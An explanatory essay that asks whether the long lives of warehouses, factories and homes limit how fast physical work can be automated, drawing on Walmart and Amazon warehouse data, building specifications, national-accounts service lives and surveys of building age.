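# Capital stock turnover and building lifetimes as a limit on the speed of physical automation

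## The argument that buildings limit the speed of automation

Physical automation means having machines do the bodily work that people do now, such as making and moving goods, growing food or cleaning a house. Most of that work happens in or around buildings, which last for decades. One argument about the economic effects of advanced AI is that if the machines that save the most labour work only in places designed for them, physical work can be automated no faster than owners replace their factories, warehouses, farm buildings and homes.

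Warehouses are the clearest example. In a traditional Walmart centre for online orders, a worker might walk up to nine miles a day, picking items from several floors of shelving spread over hundreds of thousands of square feet. In the newer kind, which Walmart announced in 2022, shuttles bring the goods to workers at picking stations. The shuttles store containers in millions of locations that fill a custom-built structure from floor to ceiling. This is an automated storage and retrieval system (AS/RS), meaning fixed racks or grids in which machines store and fetch goods. According to Walmart's *A New Era of Fulfillment* (2022), the system cuts a twelve-step process to five steps and doubles both storage capacity and the number of orders a centre can fill in a day. These are the company's figures for its own project, but half the gain would still be large.

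An older centre cannot get all of this by buying a few robots, because the storage system makes up most of the building's interior. So Walmart has been slowly building new centres. It announced four in 2022, when it already ran 31 centres for online orders, and a fifth in 2023. Stroh (2026), in *Walmart to build $1.3B fulfillment center in Georgia*, reported plans for another in Carnesville, an automated centre of 1.5 million square feet that will still create 1,000 jobs. Construction is due to start late in 2026.

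### The basic terms

The capital stock is all the buildings, machines and other durable assets in use at a given time. In *Fixed Assets by Type*, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, counts assets that producers use for a year or more, including owner-occupied houses. Physical capital consists mainly of structures and equipment. Structures are buildings and other fixed works, which BEA describes as products that are usually built where they will be used and typically have long economic lives. Equipment is the machines that people use inside them.

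Structures make up about four-fifths of the value of US fixed assets. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) put the total at $94.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, with $76.0 trillion in structures, $11.2 trillion in equipment, and the rest in software, research and other intellectual property. The structures' share supports the argument less than its size suggests, because most of it has little to do with factories or warehouses. Households and nonprofit organisations held $33.4 trillion of the total, largely in houses, and state and local governments held another $17.1 trillion, much of it in things like roads and schools.

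Embodied technology is an improvement that a firm can get only by installing new assets, as with Walmart's storage system. A program that plans shorter walks through the same old shelves is not embodied, because it only changes how the firm uses assets it already has. Part of the argument about buildings is that the best physical automation is embodied in structures. If most of it were embodied only in equipment, firms could adopt it as fast as they replace machines, which usually wear out or go out of date well before buildings do.

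A greenfield site is one that a firm builds new for its purpose, like the centre in Carnesville. A brownfield site is an existing one that the firm adapts. To retrofit is to change an existing building, or its fixed equipment, so that new technology can work there. *Walmart plans $8M phase of Texas distribution center remodel* (Gonsalves, 2026) described a modest retrofit, one stage in the renovation of a working centre, in which Walmart would install new electrical and material-handling equipment. A drop-in robot takes over human work in a site with little or no change to the site. The humanoid robot is the purest example, since its makers give it legs and hands so that it can use stairs, doors and tools meant for people.

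### Six premises

People in the trade often start from a version of this argument. In Automated Warehouse's *Automation isn't just robots; it's also the buildings they work in*, Diana Davoyan, a marketing manager at AGILOX, which sells robots for warehouse transport, wrote that 80% of US warehouses were built decades before anyone considered automation, without the power supply or layout that modern robots need. She gave no source for the number, so it deserves little weight. She also drew the opposite conclusion, that retrofitting old warehouses with small modular robots can bring them close to the performance of new ones, which favors her employer's business.

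Her case shows that the age of buildings proves nothing by itself. To get from old buildings to slow automation, the argument needs six premises:

1. The automation that saves most labour needs a site designed for it, with suitable floors, ceilings, aisles and power.
2. Owners replace sites slowly.
3. Owners will not replace them much earlier than usual, even when a better kind of site becomes available.
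4. Converting existing sites is slow or costly.
5. No machine can do the work well enough in sites as they are.
6. Firms cannot add new sites fast enough to outweigh the old.

Premise 1 connects automation to buildings. If it is false, the age of a building is no obstacle. Under premise 2, ordinary replacement is slow, and premises 3 to 6 each rule out one way automation could spread faster (early replacement, conversion, drop-in machines and expansion). If any one of these turns out to be fast, the conclusion fails.

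Premise 2, that buildings have lasted a long time, could be true while premise 3, that they will continue to do so, is false. The OECD's statistical guidance, *Service Lives and Retirement of Assets*, treats an asset's life as economic rather than physical, so it can change. Past warehouse lifetimes reflect what owners decided given the wages and machine prices of the time. An owner who kept a forty-year-old warehouse because a new one would have needed nearly as many staff may replace it once a new one needs half as many.

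Amazon provides a test case for converting existing buildings. *Amazon plans to replace more than half a million jobs with robots* (Weise, 2025) draws on internal documents about two warehouses. The one in Shreveport, Louisiana, opened in 2024 as a template for later sites. According to Amazon, its central feature is a multilevel storage system that can hold more than 30 million items. Amazon projected in the documents that the site would employ about half as many workers in 2026 as it would without automation. The other warehouse, in Stone Mountain, Georgia, is an existing building with roughly 4,000 workers. Amazon's analysts expected it to process 10% more items after an overhaul, with as many as 1,200 fewer people. With the full cut, each remaining worker would handle nearly 60% more items than before, while each Shreveport worker would handle about twice as many as without automation.

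So the old building would get a good part of the gain, but not all of it. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one compares a site with its own past and the other compares a site with a hypothetical version of itself. Both are also forecasts, and Amazon said that the documents were incomplete and that the final head count at Stone Mountain might change. Still, the figures suggest that "designed for it" in premise 1 is a matter of degree, and that the argument depends more on premise 4 than it may first seem. Conversion has to be so slow or expensive that owners mostly wait, since they might still convert a building even if a new one would give a better result.

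Something similar holds for drop-in robots. A robot that walks the aisles of an old warehouse will probably never match a purpose-built storage system, but premise 5 only requires it to do the job more cheaply than the person who walks there now. People disagree sharply about whether it soon will. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debated when AI systems could run and expand all their own physical infrastructure without human help. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gave a median of 50 years.

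Lee's reasons concerned robots far more than the places where they would work. He thought that humanoid robots lack the touch and dexterity of a human hand and would break down too often to be worth their cost. Even after a prototype could do everything a person can, he expected it to take 10 to 20 years before there were 100 million or a billion affordable ones. Cotra suspected that poor AI limits these robots more than poor hardware does, in which case better AI would make existing machines useful. Lee also remarked that for most tasks a simpler robot can already do 90% of the work if a person sets the box down next to it. This counts both for and against premise 5, because it explains why people remain in automated sites but also means that a great deal of automation can go ahead without a machine that does everything.

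Unlike the other routes, expansion does not require anyone to demolish or convert old sites. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, describes new automated factories that make up a growing share of the economy and so raise its overall growth rate. The old factories keep running but matter less each year. The paper grants that permits could slow this down, but argues that if any one country waived them and grew as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry. How fast new capacity could grow is a separate calculation. The paper's reasoning applies better to goods that can be transported than to work tied to a place, because an automated factory abroad can replace the output of an old factory at home but cannot clean an old house.

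The argument needs all six premises to hold, so it is less likely to be right than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent would give the whole argument about 26%. The premises are not independent, because cheap and capable robots could also pour concrete and move racking, which would speed up replacement, conversion and expansion together. The premises will therefore tend to be true or false together, which makes the chance that all six hold somewhat higher than 26%. They may also hold in one sector and fail in another. If one fails, buildings are not what limits the speed of automation, but a shortage of robots or power could still make it slow.

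### Four milestones

Some of the disagreement about speed comes from people forecasting different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, separate the moment when an AI capability first exists from its deployment in widely used products and from the time when it measurably changes society. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, they point out. For physical work it helps to keep four milestones apart:

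- the first fully automated site, where machines do all the routine physical work
- half of physical work automated, counting all the physical work going on at the time
- physical output doubled
- every existing site changed, so that none still runs as it did before

Forecasters cannot assume that these will arrive in the order listed. Suppose that old sites, staffed by people, produce 100 units a year, and that firms then add automated sites that produce another 100. Output has doubled, and machines now do about half of all physical work if a unit takes the same amount of work at both kinds of site. Yet the old buildings have not changed, and nobody working in them has lost a job to a machine. A forecaster who meant half of the work that people do *today* would find that none of it had been automated.

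Amazon's plans are somewhat similar. Weise reported that executives told the board in 2024 that they hoped to avoid adding to the company's US workforce in the coming years, although they expected to sell twice as many products by 2033. Amazon employed almost 1.2 million people in the US and would otherwise have needed more than 600,000 additional workers. On those figures, machines would do roughly a third of the work needed to sell twice as many products, and the number of workers would stay the same.

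Output could also double with hardly any automation of physical work. *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis by Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, describes a first stage in which AI systems direct human labourers, before robot factories arrive. People would still do the physical work in the buildings they already use, but with better instructions.

Building lifetimes affect the four milestones very differently. They hardly matter for the first fully automated site, which takes one owner and one building. They matter for the doubling of output only if firms can neither add capacity nor use the old sites better. For half of physical work, their effect depends on which of the routes is open. The time needed to reach the last milestone, changing every existing site, depends almost entirely on the slow replacement of buildings, though a quick way of converting them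 would shorten it. Cotra's milestone, an AI population that could keep itself going without people, needs one complete chain of mines, power plants and factories that run without human help, but it doesn't need the old sites to change.

### What rides on it for forecasts

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on the physical limits to growth, while people closer to AI development tend to imagine something much more radical. The series starts by supposing that free robots or AIs have replaced every worker, so the only remaining constraint is how fast factories, machines and infrastructure can produce more of themselves. If the six premises hold, the economy might take decades to reach that starting point.

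Slow physical sectors can limit growth in the whole economy even when other work speeds up enormously. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of an economy that only writes think-pieces and constructs buildings. AI that made the writing 100 times faster might only double the size of this economy, because people would still want buildings and think-pieces are a poor substitute for them. Delays in automating a task also matter. Preliminary estimates for key sectors of the US economy in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I*, suggest that the productivity of capital on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. If an old building keeps a task from being automated, the task misses that faster growth every year until someone changes the building or finds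 a workaround.

Some of the slow forecasts rest on history. Sarma and colleagues note that the gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, but they warn against assuming the same lag for AI. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of this 69-year difference comes from how the questions were worded, since wording alone has shifted the results of similar surveys by ten to fifteen years. Most of it reflects a belief that something will hold back deployment for a very long time after the machines are good enough.

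## What highly automated factories and warehouses need from their buildings

If the automation that saves the most labour needs a site designed for it, the building may be one constraint. Engineers and property firms have published figures for what such a site needs in the case of warehouses, and most older buildings fall short of them. But some kinds of automation need far more from a building than others, and few warehouses use the most demanding kind, even where the building would allow it.

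### Height, floors and space

The clear height of a warehouse, the distance from the finished floor to the lowest part of the roof frame, limits how high racks can go. According to Structure magazine, a journal for structural engineers, each rack level has to fit a pallet 56, 64 or 72 inches tall with 8 inches to spare. With 64-inch pallets, each level takes up six feet. Ignoring the rack's beams and the gap that sprinklers need, a 24-foot clear height fits four levels and a 36-foot clear height fits six, which is 50 percent more storage on the same floor. Workers on foot reach only the bottom levels, so the extra height is most useful with cranes or shuttles.

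Warehouse ceilings have been rising for decades. According to CommercialSearch's *The Future of Industrial Real Estate*, the property broker Cushman & Wakefield put the average for new warehouses at 25 feet in 1997, and twenty years later 32 feet was typical for new buildings of at least 300,000 square feet. Tenants now look for 36 to 40 feet, while older buildings have 18 to 32, according to CBRE Investment Management's *Quality and Modernity Deliver for U.S. Logistics* (2024). In Peerless Research Group's *Evaluation of Warehouse Operations & Trends* (2025), a survey of 101 readers of a logistics magazine, 44% said their most common clear height was below 30 feet, and 20% said it was 40 feet or more.

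Higher racks put more weight on each square foot of floor. CBRE Investment Management says the norm is now at least seven inches of reinforced concrete, up from four. The floor also has to be very flat. *Floor flatness*, by the lift-truck maker Yale, explains that when a truck's wheel tracks are at slightly different levels, the resulting shift at the top of the mast grows in proportion to the height of the racks. If one wheel runs an eighth of an inch higher than another five feet away, the top of a 40-foot mast shifts sideways by an inch. A driver can see this and correct for it, but a machine that moves to a stored position may miss the pallet or hit the rack.

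Engineers rate floors with two F-numbers, one for flatness (bumps) and one for levelness (tilt), and higher numbers mean a better floor (Steel King, *Concrete Floor Flatness*, 2025). According to Faropoint (2026), an investor in small warehouses, an automated storage and retrieval system (AS/RS) needs a flatness number of 50 to 100, while most existing buildings in built-up areas have 20 to 35. *EN 15620:2021*, from the European standards body CEN, sets European tolerances for steel racking. Its class 100 covers very narrow aisles where automated cranes serve racks up to 59 feet high, according to the rack maker Interlake Mecalux.

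A poor floor is hard to fix. According to CBRE Investment Management, replacing it requires emptying the building and usually breaking out the old slab, and a thicker slab can leave the ceiling at an awkward height for standard racks.

Columns interrupt rows of racks and the paths of machines. Modern warehouses space their columns at least 50 feet apart, compared with 40 to 45 feet in older ones, which removes about 30% of the columns. Trucks also need a yard about 130 feet deep to reach the loading docks quickly, and large modern warehouses have 30% more land than older ones of similar size. A system that sends out twice as many orders a day needs enough trucks to take them away, and an owner with no spare land cannot deepen the yard by rebuilding the inside.

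### Power and fire

Most automated storage and retrieval systems (AS/RS) need more electrical capacity than any other kind of warehouse automation, up to 20 times as much, according to *Applied Automation in the Warehouse Boosts Value Across Stakeholders*, a study by the large warehouse landlord Prologis. The gap between buildings is smaller, with Faropoint putting the requirement at roughly 2,000 amps and the supply in its own typical buildings at 600 to 1,200. Power is also easier to change than ceiling height, because an owner can buy a bigger connection if the local utility has the capacity.

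Fire protection is a less obvious problem. In automated storage, sprinkler water often cannot reach a fire because the gaps between containers are narrow and the containers are often open-topped plastic totes, which catch the water and also burn well. The International Code Council, which writes the model building codes used in the US, explains in *The warehouse of the future… today* that these systems have developed faster than the codes, so insurers' requirements have filled the gap, sometimes at considerable cost. Insurers have some reason to be cautious. At Ocado, a British online supermarket, a fire that started with an electrical fault in a robot in 2019 took 200 firefighters to put out, and another began in 2021 when three robots collided.

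According to the Nordic insurer If's *Top-loading automated storage and retrieval systems (ASRS)*, most existing sprinklers do not suit systems in which robots lift containers out from above. An owner may need faster sprinkler heads, a water supply that lasts up to four hours and, where feasible, a separate fire compartment. In *Automatic storage and retrieval systems (ASRS)* (2024), Fire and Rescue NSW opposes keeping any flammable goods in these systems. Part of the fire problem therefore comes from the technology and would remain in a new warehouse, though pumps, tanks and fire walls are easier to plan before construction than to add afterwards.

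Many of these figures come from firms with a commercial interest in the subject. CBRE Investment Management invests in modern warehouses and argues that technology will make old ones obsolete, while Faropoint invests in small, older warehouses and argues that AS/RS will never threaten them because it cannot fit inside. The two firms broadly agree about what an automated building needs, but Faropoint lists CBRE Investment Management among its sources, so their views may not be independent.

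### Factories

Unlike warehouses, factories have no common specification for automation, because what the building must supply depends on what the factory makes. A few requirements do recur. Parts are easiest to move automatically in a straight line, where a conveyor or cart carries them over a short, fixed route from each machine to the next. In an old factory that has grown by additions, the same part may have to cross a yard and go up a lift. A worker with a trolley can do this easily, but an automated line needs a machine for every handover.

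Heavy presses and precise machine tools often need their own foundations, to carry the load and to keep one machine's vibration from disturbing another's work. A robot arm that swings a heavy part needs a slab strong enough to hold its bolts. Each station may also need electricity, compressed air, coolant or fume extraction, and moving a machine means moving those connections too.

A production line that runs overnight without people needs enough material beside it to last until morning, a way to clear its own waste, and protection against a fire that nobody is there to notice. These needs call for floor space more than a special building. But the business research firm Gartner (2026) expects that autonomous warehouses will be able to run with less lighting and heating or cooling. The same should hold for many factory lines, though not for those that make temperature-sensitive products.

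The evidence that buildings hold automation back is weaker for factories than for warehouses. Manufacturing Dive quoted Asad Afzal of A-Safe, which sells industrial safety barriers: "Most facilities weren't built for the level of automation AI now supports." Afzal described congestion and vehicles repeatedly hitting the same places, which a firm could often fix by rearranging the floor. In a single-storey factory with a sound slab, the layout and fixed equipment are probably a bigger obstacle than the walls and roof.

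### Which machines depend most on the building

The table ranks five kinds of warehouse automation by how much they need from the site. The order is a judgement based on the requirements above, and individual products will differ. The last column gives the share of respondents in Peerless Research Group's 2025 survey who used each kind.

| Technology | What it needs from the building | Prologis' estimate of use | Peerless Research Group's survey |
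|---|---|---|---|
| Full AS/RS, with cranes or shuttles in tall racks | High ceiling, strong and very flat floor without joints, wide column spacing, large power supply, special sprinklers | 3–5% of warehouses | 18% |
| Cube storage grid | Strong, level floor and upgraded sprinklers, but less height | No separate figure | 14% |
| Conveyors and sorters | Long clear runs, power, and a floor or roof that can carry them | No separate figure | 43% |
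| Fixed robot cell | Power and a guarded patch of solid floor | No separate figure | Not asked |
| Mobile robots | Smooth floor, charging points, wireless network | At least 15% of modern US sites | 18% |

A cube storage grid is a dense block of stacked bins with robots running on top. To reach a bin, a robot first lifts out the ones above it, so a high ceiling helps less than in a crane system. *Minimizing Robot Digging Times to Retrieve Bins in Robotic-Based Compact Storage* (2023) reviews earlier work and reports that higher or fuller stacks reduce the number of bins the robots can fetch in an hour. The grid does save floor space, which makes it useful in central locations where space is expensive, as *Order Retrieval in Compact Storage Systems* (2025) points out. Many buildings in such places are old.

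Mobile robots carry shelves or bins around the floor, or follow workers and take the goods they pick. Prologis finds that they work best on very flat floors but do not need a special building. Faropoint notes that firms can rent them by subscription and return them. Mobile robots are also spreading fastest. Prologis estimates that firms add them to as much as 100 million square feet a year, compared with about 10 million for automated storage and retrieval systems (AS/RS). The share of warehouses with AS/RS has not changed since 2020.

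The two columns of figures differ on AS/RS, and other surveys give even higher numbers. Distribution Strategy Group's *Warehouse Integration Emerges as Bigger Challenge Than Automation* (2026) reports 29%, from a 2026 survey of 127 managers. In a Peerless Research Group (2024) survey of 139 buyers of handling equipment, 44% used automated storage of some kind, but this category included carousels and vertical lifts, which can be as small as a cabinet. Trade-magazine readers who buy equipment are also not a random sample of warehouses. The Prologis figure is nearer to the subject of premise 1, the system that fills a building.

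The surveys' figures for the share of sites that are highly automated overall are much closer, at 6% in the 2026 survey and 4% in the 2024 one. In the 2026 survey, 63% called their operations primarily manual, while 52% of the 2024 respondents said that picking and packing were mostly or entirely manual. Only 2% of the 2024 respondents had fully automated the retrieval of goods. L.E.K. Consulting's *US Warehouse Automation's Next Act* (2026), a survey of 200 decision-makers, found an average automation level of 2.04 on a scale from 0 (entirely manual) to 4 (almost no operators).

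The labour savings from each technology are much less certain, because the published figures come mostly from companies that run or sell the systems. Prologis quotes the pet retailer Chewy as reporting productivity gains of up to 50% from automated centres, but gives no breakdown by machine. It also quotes Walmart as crediting automation with part of a 40% fall in its net delivery cost per order, which depends on much besides warehouse labour.

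Prologis makes one comparison that bears on premise 1. It estimates that modular systems, which can go into many kinds of building, need about a third of the capital of full automation and yield about 1.5 times the gain in throughput per dollar. Together, these figures imply about half the total gain. The comparison appears to rest on estimates from two makers of modular systems, AutoStore and Kiva Robotics, so it probably favors those systems. But Amazon also expected its overhauled warehouse to get a good part of the gain planned for its new one.

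### Why so few warehouses use the most demanding systems

Nearly all new warehouse space opens without an automated storage and retrieval system (AS/RS), even though developers can choose the ceiling and floor of a new building. This suggests that old buildings are not the main obstacle to AS/RS. CBRE Investment Management counted 560 million square feet of new US logistics space in 2023 and forecast about 200 million a year after that. Firms add 10 million square feet of AS/RS each year, so even if all of it went into new buildings, it would cover at most 5% of the new space.

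Prologis' *Automation and Logistics Real Estate* (2020) put modern US logistics space at roughly 5 billion square feet, and L.E.K. Consulting puts the total at more than 20 billion. Up to a quarter of the space is therefore modern, several times the share of warehouses that have an automated storage and retrieval system (AS/RS). Some modern buildings are too low or lack enough power, but many suitable ones still have no AS/RS.

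Prologis attributes the low share to high upfront cost, inflexibility and special building needs. Managers mostly cite cost and scale. Of those in the 2026 survey who ran manual warehouses, 38% said their sites were too small to justify automation and 26% named cost as the biggest barrier. *Everyone Says Integration is Essential*, by Kardex, the storage-machine maker that sponsored the survey, lists software and a shortage of staff time as the other main obstacles. In a survey by the research firm Interact Analysis, the difficulty of integrating automation ranked above budgets and upfront cost. Food Logistics' *Complexity is No. 1 Barrier to Automation in Order Fulfillment Operations* reported that respondents also mentioned changing layouts, upgrading facilities and halting work, so buildings are part of the problem.

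Automation saves mostly on wages, so it is harder to justify in warehouses with few workers. In Peerless Research Group's 2025 survey, 40% of respondents had fewer than 25 people in their main warehouse. Faropoint says that a working AS/RS costs a tenant with 50,000 square feet at least $5 million. If such a tenant employs 20 people at $50,000 a year each and the system replaces half of them, it saves $500,000 a year and takes ten years to pay for itself, before interest and maintenance. More than 80% of the operators L.E.K. surveyed reported that their automation had paid for itself in under two years. A system that takes ten years will be hard to get approved, even in a suitable building.

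High wages and scarce land seem to make fixed automation more common. Prologis has it in 9% of its space in the Netherlands, where wages are among the highest in Europe and sites are hard to find. That figure covers one landlord's space, not all warehouses, so it is only loosely comparable with the 3–5%. Still, it is what we would expect if economics mattered more than building design.

The building may not stay a minor obstacle. Managers report whatever stops them now, and a firm that cannot justify spending $5 million never finds out whether its floor is flat enough. Better AI could make integration cheaper and rigid systems more adaptable, and cheaper machines would make automation affordable for smaller sites. Many more owners would then want an AS/RS, and for those with 24-foot ceilings, the height would become the main obstacle. Premise 1 could therefore matter more with advanced AI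 than it does today.

The same improvements would also help machines that need little from a building, perhaps even more. L.E.K. finds that 65% to 70% of annual spending on warehouse automation already goes to smaller projects in existing buildings. Gartner's prediction that half of new warehouses in developed markets will be "robot-centric" by 2030, with people optional, seems to support premise 1, but Gartner also advises firms to fill them with adaptable robots instead of single-purpose machinery, so they can change the layout without rebuilding. If new warehouses come to depend on robots that could also work in old ones, purpose-built sites will have less of an advantage.

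## How long buildings last and how old they are

Premise 2 is that owners replace sites slowly. This is hard to check against published building lifetimes, because the figures measure several different things and can differ by decades for the same building.

A building's physical life is how long it can stand safely with repairs. Its economic life usually ends sooner, when the owner would do better to replace it or sell the site. A service life is the average number of years that statisticians assume a type of asset stays in use. A tax life is the period over which the law lets an owner deduct the cost. Average age describes the buildings in use now, not the age at which owners retire them.

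The owner of a US warehouse that opened in 1995 finishes deducting its cost in 2034, under the 39-year tax life for commercial buildings. The US national accounts use a 40-year service life, which ends in 2035. The warehouse has an even chance of still standing in 2053, according to survival estimates in *Commercial Building Median Lifetimes (Years)* (2012), from the US Department of Energy's Buildings Energy Data Book. With regular repairs, the frame could probably last into the next century. But if a developer buys the site in 2027 to build apartments, the warehouse's economic life ends at 32 years, before any of those dates.

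Tax lives are the least useful of these for predicting when buildings will be replaced, because lawmakers set them partly to encourage investment. For example, a 2025 law lets the owners of many new US factories deduct the whole cost of the building in its first year, though the building should last much longer.

### Service lives in the national accounts

BEA uses service lives to estimate the value of the country's capital for the national accounts. It adds up past investment and subtracts depreciation, the yearly loss of value. For most assets, it assumes that this loss is a constant percentage, calculated by dividing the declining-balance rate by the service life. The declining-balance rate is based on resale prices where they exist, and a higher rate means that the asset loses more of its value early. For factories, the rate is 0.9747 and the service life is 31 years, so depreciation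 is 3.14% a year. The table shows BEA's figures for the four kinds of building that matter most here and the equipment used in them.

| Building | Service life | Value lost per year | Service life of the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | 31 years | 3.14% | 12 to 27 years for most industrial machinery |
| Commercial warehouses | 40 years | 2.22% | 16 years for handling equipment |
| Farm buildings | 38 years | 2.39% | 9 years for tractors, 14 for other farm machinery |
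| New homes with one to four units | 80 years | 1.14% | 11 years for household appliances |

Industrial machinery lasts 12 years in wood products, 14 in car plants and electronics, and 27 in primary metals such as steel. A car maker would therefore replace its machines about twice during the life of the building around them. Additions and alterations to a home last 40 years and major replacements last 25, which is also shorter than the life of the home itself.

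The percentages in the table are depreciation rates, which include both the retirement of buildings and the falling value of buildings that remain in use. A retirement rate is only the share of a stock that owners take out of use each year. At a depreciation rate of 2.22% a year, a group of warehouses still has about 41% of its original value after 40 years, but 2.22% is not the share of warehouses retired each year.

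### Old data and a dispute

Most of these service-life estimates are old. For factories and warehouses, BEA relies on US Treasury studies from the 1960s and 1970s. For homes it uses a 1963 book by the economists Raymond Goldsmith and Robert Lipsey, and for farm buildings it uses Department of Agriculture studies. BEA acknowledges that service lives should change with technology and business conditions, but it lacks the data to vary most of them, so it assigns 40 years to a warehouse built in 1950 and to one built in 2020. A comparison with companies' book values showed no systematic bias from this, but it covered only 1959 to 1981.

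The depreciation rates come mainly from work by the economists Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff around 1980. For buildings, they used a 1972 Treasury survey that asked owners when their building was built, when they bought it and what they paid, excluding land. Only buildings that have survived can be sold, so sale prices overstate the average value of all the buildings originally built. To correct for this, Hulten and Wykoff multiplied each price by the estimated chance of a building surviving to that age. They had direct evidence for factories and commercial buildings but none for farm structures. For farm structures and homes, BEA uses the average declining-balance rate for business structures.

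Newer studies find that buildings lose value much faster. Statistics Canada requires firms to report the age and price of assets they sell or scrap. From more than 50,000 such reports between 1985 and 2010, its researchers estimated that most buildings lose 6% to 8% of their value a year, compared with 2% to 3% in the US accounts. A Japanese government survey of disposals gave similar rates. Sheharyar Bokhari and David Geltner reached a similar result in 2019 from more than 100,000 sales of US commercial property between 2001 and 2014.

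Bokhari and Geltner's work shows that much of the gap comes from owners' spending on improvements, which hides part of a building's loss in value. Suppose a ten-year-old building sells for $100 and an identical eleven-year-old one would sell for $97, but its owner has just spent $1 on improvements, which raises the price to $98. Sale prices show a loss of 2%, although the building lost 3% before the improvements. For a 25-year-old commercial building, they found that the price fell by 3.1% a year and that owners also spent about 3.5% of the property's value each year on improvements, so the full loss was about 6.6% a year.

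The dispute remains open. The 1972 survey asked owners to leave land out of their prices, but the Canadian researchers suspect that some included it, which would make the buildings seem to hold their value better. Others have worried that Canadian firms report rounded ages, or lives taken from tax tables. Improvements are also hard to tell from repairs in company records.

Applying the Canadian depreciation rates from 1985 onward would lower the estimated value of US business assets in 2018 by about 40%, mostly because of structures. The choice of rates matters less for premise 2. Owners who put 3.5% of a building's value back into it every year do so to keep it in use, so faster depreciation doesn't necessarily mean earlier demolition. It does suggest that an old building is worth less to its owner than its value in the US accounts, which could make early replacement cheaper.

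### How long buildings stand

Estimates of how long commercial buildings stand are longer than BEA's service lives. In the Buildings Energy Data Book, the median warehouse lasts 58 years. Two-thirds of warehouses are still standing at 41 years, about the age at which BEA assumes the average one has gone out of use, and a third are still standing at 82. Large offices last longest, with a median of 65 years, while the median for shops and restaurants is 50. These figures come from assumptions in a government energy model rather than a count of demolitions, and the model may underestimate survival. The Buildings Energy Data Book also reports an estimate from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a federal research centre, of a 70 to 75 year median for all commercial buildings.

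The gap between assumed service life and actual age is wider for factories. According to *U.S. Manufacturing Renaissance* (2025), by the property broker JLL, the average US manufacturing building is 51 years old, and 52% are between 30 and 60. That average is 20 years more than the 31-year service life that BEA assumes for factories.

The two sources differ partly because they measure different things. BEA's investment figures include whole buildings but also additions, renovations and new wiring, which usually have shorter lives than a building's frame. JLL counts standing buildings, some of which may be nearly empty or no longer fully used for manufacturing. It also earns fees from companies that move to newer buildings, so it has a reason to stress the age of existing ones. Even so, the difference is large enough to make the 31-year figure a poor estimate of how long factory buildings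 last. The official service lives are probably too short, which makes premise 2 of the argument about automation somewhat stronger than they suggest.

### How old the stock is now

The best national data on commercial buildings are in the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *2018 CBECS Survey Data* (2021). EIA lists no newer edition. The survey excludes factories and farm buildings. The median building was 36 years old in 2018. The median square foot of floor space was a few years younger, probably because newer buildings tend to be larger. The next table shows when the floor space was built, using figures from EIA's *Year constructed, floorspace, 2018* (2021).

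| Period of construction | Warehouse space, billion sq ft | Share of warehouse space | Share of all commercial space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1946 | 0.7 | 4% | 10% |
| 1946–1959 | 1.2 | 7% | 7% |
| 1960s | 1.4 | 8% | 11% |
| 1970s | 2.8 | 16% | 14% |
| 1980s | 2.3 | 13% | 14% |
| 1990s | 3.5 | 20% | 16% |
| 2000s | 3.1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2010–2018 | 2.5 | 14% | 11% |

More than a third of warehouse space was built before 1980 and was still in use after about 40 years or more. Warehouses were newer than commercial buildings in general, and half of warehouse space dated from about 1991 or later. EIA gives standard errors of 13% to 21% for the figures for single periods, so the true amount for any one decade could easily be a quarter higher or lower.

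EIA's warehouse category also includes many buildings that are unlikely to be filled with robots. Marohl (2021), in *Warehouses were the most common U.S. commercial building type as of 2018*, explains that it covers public rental storage units, refrigerated warehouses and distribution centres. In 2018 the country had just over a million such buildings with a total of 17.4 billion square feet, or about 17,000 square feet each. Their number grew by 26% between 2012 and 2018, against 7% for all commercial buildings. Construction alone seems unlikely to explain the increase in the Midwest, from 163,000 to 307,000, and some of it may be sampling error.

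Property brokers' figures cover larger markets and show a similar pattern in age. In a 2018 study of 56 markets by the broker CBRE, the average age of warehouses had risen from 26 to 34 years in a decade, according to Transport Topics' *New Warehouses Needed to Meet E-Commerce Demands, CBRE Study Shows*. Connect CRE reported from the same study that keeping the average age constant would have taken 275 million square feet of new space a year, while construction had averaged about 100 million. The 275 million figure follows from simple arithmetic, because every standing warehouse gets a year older each year, and with an average age of 34, new space equal to about a thirty-third of the study's 9.1 billion square feet would offset this. The calculation seems to ignore demolition, which also lowers the average if the oldest buildings go first.

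Average building age varies a lot by market. CBRE found averages of 28 to 37 years in the newest large markets, including Phoenix, Houston and the Inland Empire east of Los Angeles. In the oldest, including Detroit, Philadelphia, northern New Jersey and Los Angeles, the averages were 47 to 60 years. So a warehouse operator in Los Angeles may have to choose from much older buildings than a competitor an hour's drive inland.

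A building's age is also a poor guide to the age of its wiring, roof or walls. According to EIA's survey, about half of the commercial floor space that existed before 2013 had some renovation between 2000 and 2018, and the share was nearly 60% for buildings from the 1960s. Around 18% of the pre-2013 space had an electrical upgrade and 22% an upgrade to fire, safety or security systems, both of which automated storage can need. Only about 5% had any structural upgrade. Owners evidently renew the parts that are easy to reach and usually leave the roof height and column spacing unchanged.

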